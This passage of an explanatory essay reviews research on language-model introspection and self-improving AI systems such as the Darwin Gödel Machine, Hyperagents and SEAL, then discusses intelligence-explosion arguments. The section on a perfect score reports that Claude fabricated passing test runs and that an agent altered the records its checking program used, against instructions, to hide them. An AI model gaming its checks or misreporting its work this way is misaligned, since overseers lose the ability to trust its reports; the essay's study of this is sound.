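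Temperature is a hard test because the computer applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities for the next word, so no layer of the network has to represent it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can sound as if it is reporting a setting when it is only judging a piece of writing, but it is weaker evidence about states that do exist inside the network.

### Detecting injected concepts

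In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested a model's reports about its internal states by changing those states. Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about dust", subtracted its average activity for other words, and used the difference as the pattern for dust. Lindsey then told the model in a prompt that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity in one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

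A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes cases where the model could have inferred the concept from what it had already written. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

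Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes. They didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. Models with only basic training often raised false alarms, and none had a success rate above its false-alarm rate, so the ability seems to depend on later training.

The model usually failed to report weak injections, and strongly injected concepts dominated its response. In one case, the injected concept was "ocean". The model said it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. The injection had influenced what the model wrote without leading to a correct report.

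When faults are rare, most of a model's alarms can be false even if it raised no false alarms in testing. If a model raises none in 100 trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Suppose one check in 100 contains a fault and the model detects 20 per cent of faults. In 10,000 checks, it would report 20 of the 100 faults. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, it would also raise 297 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 16 would be real. If the false-alarm rate is zero, every alarm is worth investigating, but the model still misses 80 faults.

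Lindsey also told the models what to look for, but a self-improving system often won't have that information. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent of trials with one. Only two of the 50 answers given during an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

### What the models are detecting

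Other researchers have found similar effects in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts, and also attributes the ability mainly to later training. But the prompt's wording can matter a great deal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent when the prompt included a document about introspection, although such a document helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

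Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, find that large open models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't reliably identify what. The models then tend to name common, concrete things. Lindsey saw a similar pattern when one version of Claude Opus 4 gave false alarms, in which it most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant". An alarm without reliable content can show that a system needs checking, but not which part to fix.

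Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are specifically detecting changes to their internal activity. In Lindsey's main experiment, the model was also in an unusual state in every trial with an injection. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activity unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They tested open models because they couldn't alter Claude's activity.

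Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and no injection. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama's accuracy was near chance and Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened. They conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the reports. They don't conclude that the models can't introspect, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell injections from manipulated prompts.

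Another of Lindsey's experiments gives some evidence that Claude can distinguish its thoughts from the text it reads. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could name the concept when asked about its thoughts and copy out the sentence when asked about the text. All the models did better than chance, but they didn't have to decide where an unusual state had come from.

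Singh and colleagues also want evidence that a model represents its own states as states, which even success in the three-way test wouldn't provide. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the network's activity exceeded some threshold might be very accurate. Such a rule would be good enough for self-improvement, just as a smoke alarm is useful without any concept of fire. Confusing a prompt with an injection is more serious in practice, because an improver should fix a bad prompt by rewriting it and a fault in the network by changing the network.

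### How much of its activity a model can report

A language model's activity varies in many directions, and the model might be able to report its activity along some but not others. Ji-An and colleagues tested this with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They chose one direction and labelled sentences about moral and immoral acts 0 or 1, according to where the model's activity for each sentence fell along that direction. After seeing labelled examples, the model had to label a new sentence.

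The models did best when the direction separated moral sentences from immoral ones. Among other directions, they usually did better on those that accounted for more of the variation in their activity. They did much worse than an ideal observer with full access to that activity. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their activity, a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the whole.

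Singh and colleagues argue that the models may not have been monitoring even that part. If the label follows morality, a model can get it right by judging whether the sentence describes something immoral. To remove this shortcut, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction, so the direction had no clear meaning. The model's activity still determined where each sentence fell along that direction, but the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For directions that Ji-An and colleagues had found without using moral labels, a simple classifier did as well as the model or better, using only the representations of the words before the network's layers had processed them.

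Together, the classifier's success and the shuffled-label result leave little reason to think that the models were reading their own activity, although the classifier's success doesn't prove that they used the same shortcut. The small space may just be the directions that a good reader can guess from the text.

The same objection applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), in which models read claims that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They then reported, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activity favoured one of the two answers, and were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, and these were right 48 to 57 per cent of the time.

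### Controlling internal activity

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to move their activity in a chosen direction, either by writing a suitable sentence or while processing a sentence the researchers supplied. The effect was much smaller with supplied sentences. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activity along the moral direction beyond the usual range. Singh and colleagues reply that this result may show only that models can choose what to write.

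Newer experiments try to separate these explanations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses a stricter design that requires privileged access, and finds significant control in some settings across four open models and three datasets. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which a score based on a model's activity could rise:

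- The conversation reveals which sentences score well, so no access to the activity is necessary.
- The model chooses its sentences by using access to its own activity.
- The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

Having a different model write the sentences rules out the second explanation. The paper reports that models have limited control over their activity.

These results matter to an improver that uses a measurement of internal activity, such as the strength of the toxic persona feature, as a test. Even without privileged access, a system that can learn which sentences produce a good reading can score well without improving, much as the heuristic H59 did in EURISKO.

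### Whether self-improvement needs privileged access

Zhang and colleagues call the abilities of present models "quasi-introspection" and argue that complete autonomous self-improvement requires more than this. The experiments support the description, since most of the models' reports about themselves are unreliable and some may not be introspective at all. But they don't support the claim about self-improvement, because a system can get the same information by studying a copy of itself from outside.

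Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical application, because anyone who wants to know what a model would do with a prompt can give it the prompt. Running a copy of the model on 1,000 prompts measures its rate of a given mistake to within about three percentage points, and this method works for film reviews as well as for single letters. A program can also record the copy's activity exactly and analyse it with sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing. For 36 + 59, researchers using outside tools found the mechanism for sums near 92, which the model's own explanation had left out.

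Outside tools also miss things, and they can take a lot of computation. A model's report is only a few words long, so it might help to decide which tests to run. As in the earlier illustration with 1,000 components, narrowing the search can avoid many tests, even if the report is often wrong. Suppose ten of 100 possible changes are good, and the system predicts correctly whether each one is good 70 per cent of the time. If it tested only the changes it predicted were good, it would test seven good ones and 27 bad ones. About one test in five would find a good change, instead of one in ten, but the system would miss three good changes.

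Predictions save time here because they take little computation and are right more often than chance. Another model that predicted the results just as well would save just as much time. Privileged access would help only if the system's own predictions were more accurate, or equally accurate with less computation, which is roughly what Song and colleagues require in their stricter definition.

The best case for privileged access probably concerns goals. An AI that doesn't know which goal it acquired in training can test a copy of itself only in the situations it thinks of, while an accurate report of the goal could also cover situations it hasn't thought of. Binder and colleagues hope that introspective models could one day report their goals. But such a report would be hard to check, because the AI couldn't test it in the situations it hadn't thought of. The models in Binder and colleagues'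 experiments couldn't even predict better than an outsider whether a follow-up question would change their answers.

### Testing whether better reports lead to better changes

The experiments described here measure how accurate a model's reports are, not whether accurate reports help the model write better changes to itself. Poor reports may do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which language models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often performed worse after revising it.

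An experiment could build on the design of Plunkett and colleagues, because in that design the researchers know the true answer. They would fine-tune many copies of a model, each to give different random weights to the attributes of a flat, and choose one set of weights as the target. Each copy would report its weights, and a model would then write training examples meant to move that copy to the target. The researchers would train the copy on those examples and measure how close its weights came to the target.

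To find out what the reports contribute, they would compare changes written with:

- the copy's own report, before any training in self-reporting
- its report after such training
- a report taken from a different copy
- an estimate that an outside program makes by watching the copy's decisions
- no information about the weights.

The same separate model should write all the changes. Otherwise, training in self-reporting might make a copy better at writing changes as well as at reporting on itself, and nobody could tell which improvement had helped. The outside program should also get the same amount of computation as the self-reports.

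If 30 per cent of changes help when the writer has no report and 40 per cent help when it has one, the experiment would need about 360 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also need to repeat it with faults that nobody had planted, because a model may report five weights from a recent round of fine-tuning much more accurately than whatever makes it bad at long programming tasks.

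## What self-rewriting AI systems look at and what they gain

A language model that reports its internal states poorly can still read its own code and the records of its failures. Most AI systems that rewrite themselves use this code and these records to change the scaffold around the model, though a few change the model's parameters instead. The important facts about each system are what it observes, what it writes, what it cannot change, who judges the result and how much it improves.

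### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a system built to improve at programming. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, but this system tests its rewrites instead. It starts with a single agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each of 80 rounds produces one changed version, and an archive keeps every version that can still edit code.

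A round goes as follows.

1. Choose a parent from the archive. The choice is random but favours agents with high scores and few working children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has nine working children is about as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20 per cent and has none.
2. Diagnose a weakness. A language model reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted solution and the test results. The model then proposes one general improvement.
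3. Write the instruction. The same model phrases its proposal as a GitHub issue, the kind of note programmers use to request a feature.
4. Make the change. The parent receives the issue and adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. Test the new agent. It attempts ten programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the best agents attempt 200.

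A separate model from the one that powers the agent makes the diagnosis. The main text of the paper describes each parent as analysing its own logs, but an appendix explains that OpenAI's o1 did this because it reasoned better than the other models available. Claude then wrote the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues see no fundamental reason why an agent couldn't make its own diagnosis, and other systems work this way. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA, another coding agent from 2025, uses one sub-agent to study the archive and propose an improvement, and a second to implement it.

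If we count o1 as part of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the machine examines itself. If we count only the coding agent, an outside model examines it and tells it what to change. Either way, the examination is partial, because o1 sees only one failure at a time and nothing of what happens inside Claude's network. People also helped o1 by giving it a prompt that explained how the agent's code was organised, warned against infinite loops, and included the hidden tests that the agent had failed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues searched the logs and changes for memorised answers to those tests and found none.

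Most of the changes were features that a human programmer might have requested. The original editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file. One version added a command that replaces a piece of text if it occurs exactly once in the file, and many later improvements built on that version. Other versions made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

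Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. They also ran ablations, which are runs with one component removed.

| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
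| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the full system's gain was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The third run never used the improved agents to make further improvements. The system still gained 19 of the 30 points it could gain on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on better agents making better changes. The rest is evidence that better agents do make better changes. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap there. Repeating the SWE-bench run is expensive because each run costs about $22,000.

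Without an archive, each new agent had to build on the latest working one, and a bad change made later progress harder. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested a version that always built on the best agent so far, and it reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30.0 per cent on Polyglot. Going back to mediocre agents therefore added about ten points on SWE-bench, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The improver stuck at the crease in the earlier cost function had the same problem, because it accepted only changes that helped immediately.

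Changing their own code remained risky for the agents. Only 51.3 per cent of those that the full system produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in each of the two ablations. None of these runs removed o1's diagnosis of the logs, so they don't show how much it contributed.

The improved scaffold also helped other models on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent scored 19.0 per cent and the improved one 59.5. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0 and 33.0. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report a similar transfer on Polyglot, but the improved agent led by only 1.3 points with one Claude model and 1.2 with another, about three tasks out of 225. Agents in the Polyglot run had used o3-mini to solve the tasks, so many of the changes may have corrected weaknesses specific to that model.

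SWE-bench has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. A score of 50 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how much real programming an agent can do. The comparison between the first and last agents is more reliable, because both ran on the same model and took the same tests. The last agent's better scaffold might have gained some points just by drawing out solutions that the model had memorised. But the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, and memorised SWE-bench solutions wouldn't have helped it there.

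### A perfect score without a solution

Claude sometimes made up test runs with passing results. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this problem. A program scored each agent from 0 to 2 by checking its records for signs of made-up runs. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its lineage, but it had changed the records that the program relied on, so the made-up runs continued without being detected.

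EURISKO's heuristic H59 exploited an unchanged scoring rule, while this agent altered the evidence its judge used. It did so despite instructions to leave the relevant part of the records alone. The read-only check on users' files had the same weakness as the judge, because both depended on something the system could rewrite.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents gamed the evaluation more often when they could see the code that checked them, so they hid that code from the agents. Seeing part of the system did help the researchers, who found out what the agent with the perfect score had done because they could read its edit.

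### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by their own scores, which are a poor guide to how well their descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group at the Saudi university KAUST, therefore looks at whole families. Its measure is called clade metaproductivity, a clade being an agent together with all its descendants:

clade metaproductivity = tasks the clade solved / tasks the clade attempted

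Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 60, while agent B solves 10 of 20 and its descendants solve 40 of 60. A has the better score, but A's clade (A and its descendants) solved only 40 per cent of its tasks and B's solved 62.5 per cent, so the search will usually choose B as the next parent. To allow for chance, the search draws a random value from each clade's plausible range, which gives clades with few results a fair chance of being chosen.

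*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to implement Schmidhuber's proof-based machine, provided that the standard of success never changes. Nobody has perfect knowledge of it, since it depends on descendants that don't exist yet. A rough estimate can still guide the search, though it contains no information about what any part of an agent does.

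### Comparing several failures

The log of one failed attempt can mislead, because the agent may have failed for a reason specific to that task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley search but lets an agent compare two logs before it edits itself. Some comparisons use logs from the same agent on two tasks, to find a recurring weakness. Others use logs from agents of two families on the same task. If one agent succeeded, the other can look for what it did differently and adapt the idea to its own code.

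Suppose an agent has 100 components and each task depends on ten of them, chosen at random. One failure narrows the fault to ten components. If a second task fails because of the same component, the fault must be among the components that both tasks use, and on average they share fewer than two. A shorter list means fewer trials, as in the earlier illustration with 1,000 components.

Liu and colleagues prove that comparison improves the chance of a correct repair in a model of this kind, but the proof assumes that the evidence is sound. If the two tasks failed for different reasons, both faults may lie outside the shared components, and comparison would then lead the agent to look in the wrong place. They also ran simulations in which comparing logs led to faster progress. But these took the advantage of comparison as an input, so they show how much such an advantage would help, not whether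 it exists.

Their experiments with real agents are better evidence. The system changed only the scaffold and raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The same scaffold scored 96.9 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over methods that read one log at a time. Their full system also tests agents more often on tasks that other agents have failed, so comparing logs may not explain all of its advantage.

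### Rewriting the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could never change the prompt o1 used to make a diagnosis. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program. The meta agent can read the code and all earlier results, and can rewrite anything in the program, including itself. It can't change the underlying language model, the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

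On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They also predicted whether conferences would accept research papers, and wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Their prediction accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an existing human-designed AI reviewer. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. With the meta agent frozen in its original form, the final prediction accuracy was 0 and the robot score reached only 0.213. These are medians of five runs.

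The starting scores of zero exaggerate the gains. The first agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning to use the right one.

Some of the changes gave the hyperagent better ways to observe itself. It wrote a program to track its scores across generations and built a memory to store its conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that generation 55 had the best accuracy in judging papers, 63 per cent, but was too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced. It later noted that it had over-corrected and was accepting 94 per cent of papers, and its next change introduced stricter grounds for rejection. These notes are a self-model in a modest sense, because they describe how the system behaves and suggest what to change, but they do not describe how the underlying model reaches a verdict.

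Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the improvement procedure had itself improved. They gave hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not change itself during the test. The original meta agent made a median gain of zero, and the evolved ones gained 0.63. Most of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, the part that writes improvements. Transferring it alone gave a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10.

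The starting graders scored zero here too, the original one because of its format. A meta agent that had already solved this problem once may have gained a lot by solving it again. When the researchers started from a working grader, the gain was much smaller, with accuracy on the full benchmark rising from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent after 200 rounds.

### Letting the judge improve

All these systems need an outside standard, but some tasks lack a good one. For example, no test suite can determine whether a research paper is well written. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore improves its judges along with its agents. It divides the search into periods. In each period, one fixed AI judge scores the agents while the system develops rival judges and tests them on examples with known answers, such as human reviewers' decisions. A rival replaces the current judge at the end of the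 period only if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge.

The paper-writing experiments also rewarded new judges for rejecting papers that earlier judges had accepted. This was meant to correct judges that were too lenient towards AI-written work, and it produced one that was equally strict with human and AI authors. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers by the evolved writers, up from 21.8 per cent. This is evidence that the papers appeal to AI reviewers, who may miss the same flaws as the judges.

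The coding results are easier to trust because the final scores came from ordinary tests. The system developed a code reviewer alongside its programmer, both running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, the programmer solved 82.1 per cent of tasks it hadn't seen during the search, compared with 75.0 per cent for a Huxley-style search with fixed judges. The gap was smaller on Polyglot, at 71.7 per cent against 69.9. Most of the accepted edits, 83 per cent on DeepSWE and 90 per cent on Polyglot, changed code that the programmer and the reviewer shared, so one edit could help both.

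The system has no control over the scoring program or the examples with known answers. If it could choose its own standard for judges, it could promote lenient ones and appear to improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the method can go.

### Models that change their own weights

A scaffold can improve without the model learning anything. The idea of a network that changes its own weights is much older. In 1993, Schmidhuber described a neural network with a "self-referential" weight matrix. As it ran, the network used some of its outputs to select a connection by its address, then read or changed the weight there. It could examine itself one weight at a time without storing a second copy of itself. But knowing a single weight's value is little help in deciding what to do with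 it, so the network had to learn from experience which changes were useful.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a less direct method in which the model never reads its weights. The model writes a "self-edit", which consists of training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate, and an ordinary training program uses it to update the weights. For example, if the model has to learn a passage stating that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, it might write "Work on the bridge began in 1924" and train on that and other consequences of the passage.

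The model learns to write better edits by reinforcement learning. It writes several edits, and the program applies each one and tests the updated model. The program then trains the original model to write more edits like the successful ones. In one experiment, where the updated models answered questions about a passage without seeing it, accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent. Training data from SEAL also worked better than data from GPT-4.1, a larger and more capable model.

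This result does not establish that a model has better information than other models about what it needs to learn, because SEAL's model had been trained to write such data, with its own test results as feedback, and GPT-4.1 had not. A fair test of privileged access would train another model to write data for SEAL's model with the same feedback, as Binder and colleagues did for predictions of behaviour.

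Much of SEAL's process is fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold, but that SEAL restricts self-edits to data and settings for a fixed weight-update method. People also provide the template for these edits.

Forgetting is a particular danger for a system like this, because further training can damage knowledge unrelated to the new passage. If a model is rewarded only for tests on that passage, the damage doesn't lower its reward. In their paper on the introspection threshold, Zhang and colleagues warn of a related danger called model collapse. When each generation of models trains on text that earlier ones produced, variety gradually disappears, and even a small proportion of such text can start the process. SEAL has some protection because its passages and questions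 come from outside the system.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves whatever program its users give it. One of those programs was part of the process that trains the language models AlphaEvolve runs on, and AlphaEvolve made that part faster. This counts as self-improvement, at least for the company's system as a whole, although AlphaEvolve used the same method it uses on any other program.

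*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A programmer provides instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs each new version, and the best correct programs go into a database that the models draw on when proposing further changes. The search keeps some variety among these programs, for much the same reason that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive.

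AlphaEvolve doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training process, as long as the new code gives the right results. Working on only one part also limits the gain. If that part takes 4 per cent of the training time and the new version takes a quarter less time, training becomes only 1 per cent shorter. The next model is no more intelligent unless someone uses the time saved to train it for longer.

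People decide what counts as an improvement, and this can take most of the effort. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months finding constraints they had failed to state and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### How much the diagnosis contributes

The systems vary a good deal in how much of themselves they examine.

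| System | What it reads | What it can change | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its code and one failed log | Its scaffold | Programming tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same, plus its descendants' results | Its scaffold | Programming tests |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its code and one or two logs, sometimes another agent's | Its scaffold | Programming tests |
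| Hyperagents | Its code and all earlier results | Its scaffold, including the improvement procedure | Tests and human decisions |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Its code and results on training tasks | The same, plus its AI judges | Tests and AI judges, which must match known answers |
| SEAL | The new passage or task | Its weights, through training data and settings | Questions about the passage, or new puzzles |
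| AlphaEvolve | The program it has to improve, and scores | That program | An evaluator that people write |

SEAL and AlphaEvolve improve with hardly any self-observation, which supports the view that much of a system's improvement can come from testing. Diagnosis can still help the other systems, and the clearest evidence for this comes from an experiment by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the paper and robot tasks with its original diagnostic step, which was designed for programming, and its median score was zero on both. After they rewrote that step by hand for each task, the scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348.

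So the same kind of search can fail or succeed depending on how it looks for faults. But this compares a bad diagnosis with a good one, and a bad diagnosis may be worse than none. The people who rewrote the step also knew the tasks, so some of the improvement came from their knowledge. Having the agent improve itself without logs, but with the same number of tests, would separate the value of diagnosis from the value of trying changes.

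### Where the gains level off

In their work on the introspection threshold, Zhang and colleagues report that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Their example is Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers but stops improving after a few rounds. Systems with outside tests keep improving for longer. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, claims that the system keeps improving as it gets more computing power. The main runs on SWE-bench and Polyglot stopped after 80 rounds, and the project's paper leaves open whether longer runs would bring further gains. When the starting agent made every change, the gains tapered off early.

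The hyperagents' head start also faded. After 200 rounds of grading mathematics, with the meta agent now free to change, those that had evolved on other subjects scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

On DeepSWE, the Huxley-style search stopped finding better programmers, while the Red Queen search kept finding them. Iacob and colleagues also tested the finished programmers with more reasoning effort, letting the model think longer before it acts.

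| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a simple scaffold | Huxley-style search | Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the model scores 13.3 points higher with the Red Queen scaffold than with a simple one. At high effort, the gain is only 2.7 points, and the Huxley-style scaffold does slightly worse than the simple one. Some of the improvements these searches found apparently substitute for longer thinking. Both searches ran at low effort, so a search at high effort might find improvements that help more there.

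Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model also limits what any scaffold can do. They suggest that a future system could rewrite the program that trains its model, but they didn't attempt this because training takes so much computing power.

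## Whether improvement in parts compounds

AI companies have the computing power to train new models, and they are giving existing models a growing share of the development work. If each model helps build a better one, the improvements could compound, as in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. But many separate improvements won't necessarily compound.

### Two inferences and what they assume

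Even if the friend's objection is right and no system can know itself completely, it doesn't follow that no system can keep improving itself, or that there will be no explosion. The theorems about self-reference don't establish that runaway improvement requires complete self-knowledge, and Good's machine needs only to be a good designer.

A better sceptical argument is that as systems become more complicated, the difficulty of finding the next improvement may grow faster than their ability to find it. Progress would then slow down, however completely each system understood itself.

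The opposite inference, that each partial gain makes the next one easier and so the gains will compound, also needs a premise. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his work, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "explosion" in much the same sense as Good. His argument for an explosion depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

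If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But Chalmers accepts that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. In both cases, every generation is better than the last.

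The thesis has to hold only for some kind of system, and only for enough generations to reach whatever level counts as superintelligence. It doesn't involve self-knowledge, because each system could design its successor from scratch.

Whether the thesis is true depends partly on how we measure intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. A steady gain of 100 Elo points a year multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in those odds.

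Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of an explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence of it does not succeed. In the version Thorstad criticises, the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate and cause a discontinuity in human history. This criticism is harder to answer than the friend's because it concerns how much each gain contributes to the next.

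### The ceiling set by an unimproved part

In the earlier search for duplicate customer records, the comparison routine took 60 of the program's 100 seconds. Speeding up that routine alone leaves the other 40 seconds unchanged, so it can never make the program more than 2.5 times as fast.

In general, let p be the fraction of the original time that an improver can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that fraction becomes. If the whole job originally took one unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

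total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). This limit is 2.5 for p = 0.6 and 5 for p = 0.8. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in s. With p = 0.6, making the improved part ten times faster gives a total speed-up of about 2.2, and making it 100 times faster gives only about 2.5.

When some parts of a system get faster, the parts that don't will limit how much faster the whole can get. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it applies to organisations too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own research, reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

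The ceiling rises if each round of improvement brings new parts within reach. Suppose the reachable share of AI research goes from 60 per cent to 80, then 90, then 95. The ceiling goes from 2.5 to 5, 10 and 20, and it keeps doubling for as long as each round halves the share still out of reach. If the reachable share instead goes from 60 per cent to 70, then 75, then 77.5, the ceiling goes from 2.5 to 3.3, 4 and 4.4, and never reaches 5. In both cases each round adds half as much new work as the one before, but in the second case a fifth of the work always stays out of reach.

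It matters whether improving one part of a system helps with the others. A model that writes code faster won't shorten a two-week training run unless some of that code makes training more efficient. Complete self-knowledge wouldn't necessarily help either, since a system could understand exactly why the run takes two weeks and still be unable to shorten it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of unevenness to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI repeatedly halves the computing power the second process needs, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, but never below 50. Progress is fast at first, then stalls unless AI starts to improve the first process too. A spurt can also end because a part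 has little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

A fixed ceiling on improvement can still allow large gains. A company working at five times its old speed would do ten years of research in two.

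### How long each round takes

Even if every gain makes the next one larger, an explosion also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Ord calls this the generation time and thinks economists' models have neglected it. Many of those models treat improvement as continuous, so if each doubling of a system's capability multiplies its rate of improvement by a fixed factor greater than two, capability reaches infinity at a definite date. But real improvement comes in steps, because someone has to train or at least modify a system before it can help with the next one.

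If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can then grow extraordinarily fast but cannot become infinite by any date. Ord shows that reaching infinity in a finite time requires two things:

- The times taken by all the steps, however many there are, must add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the steps must add up without limit.

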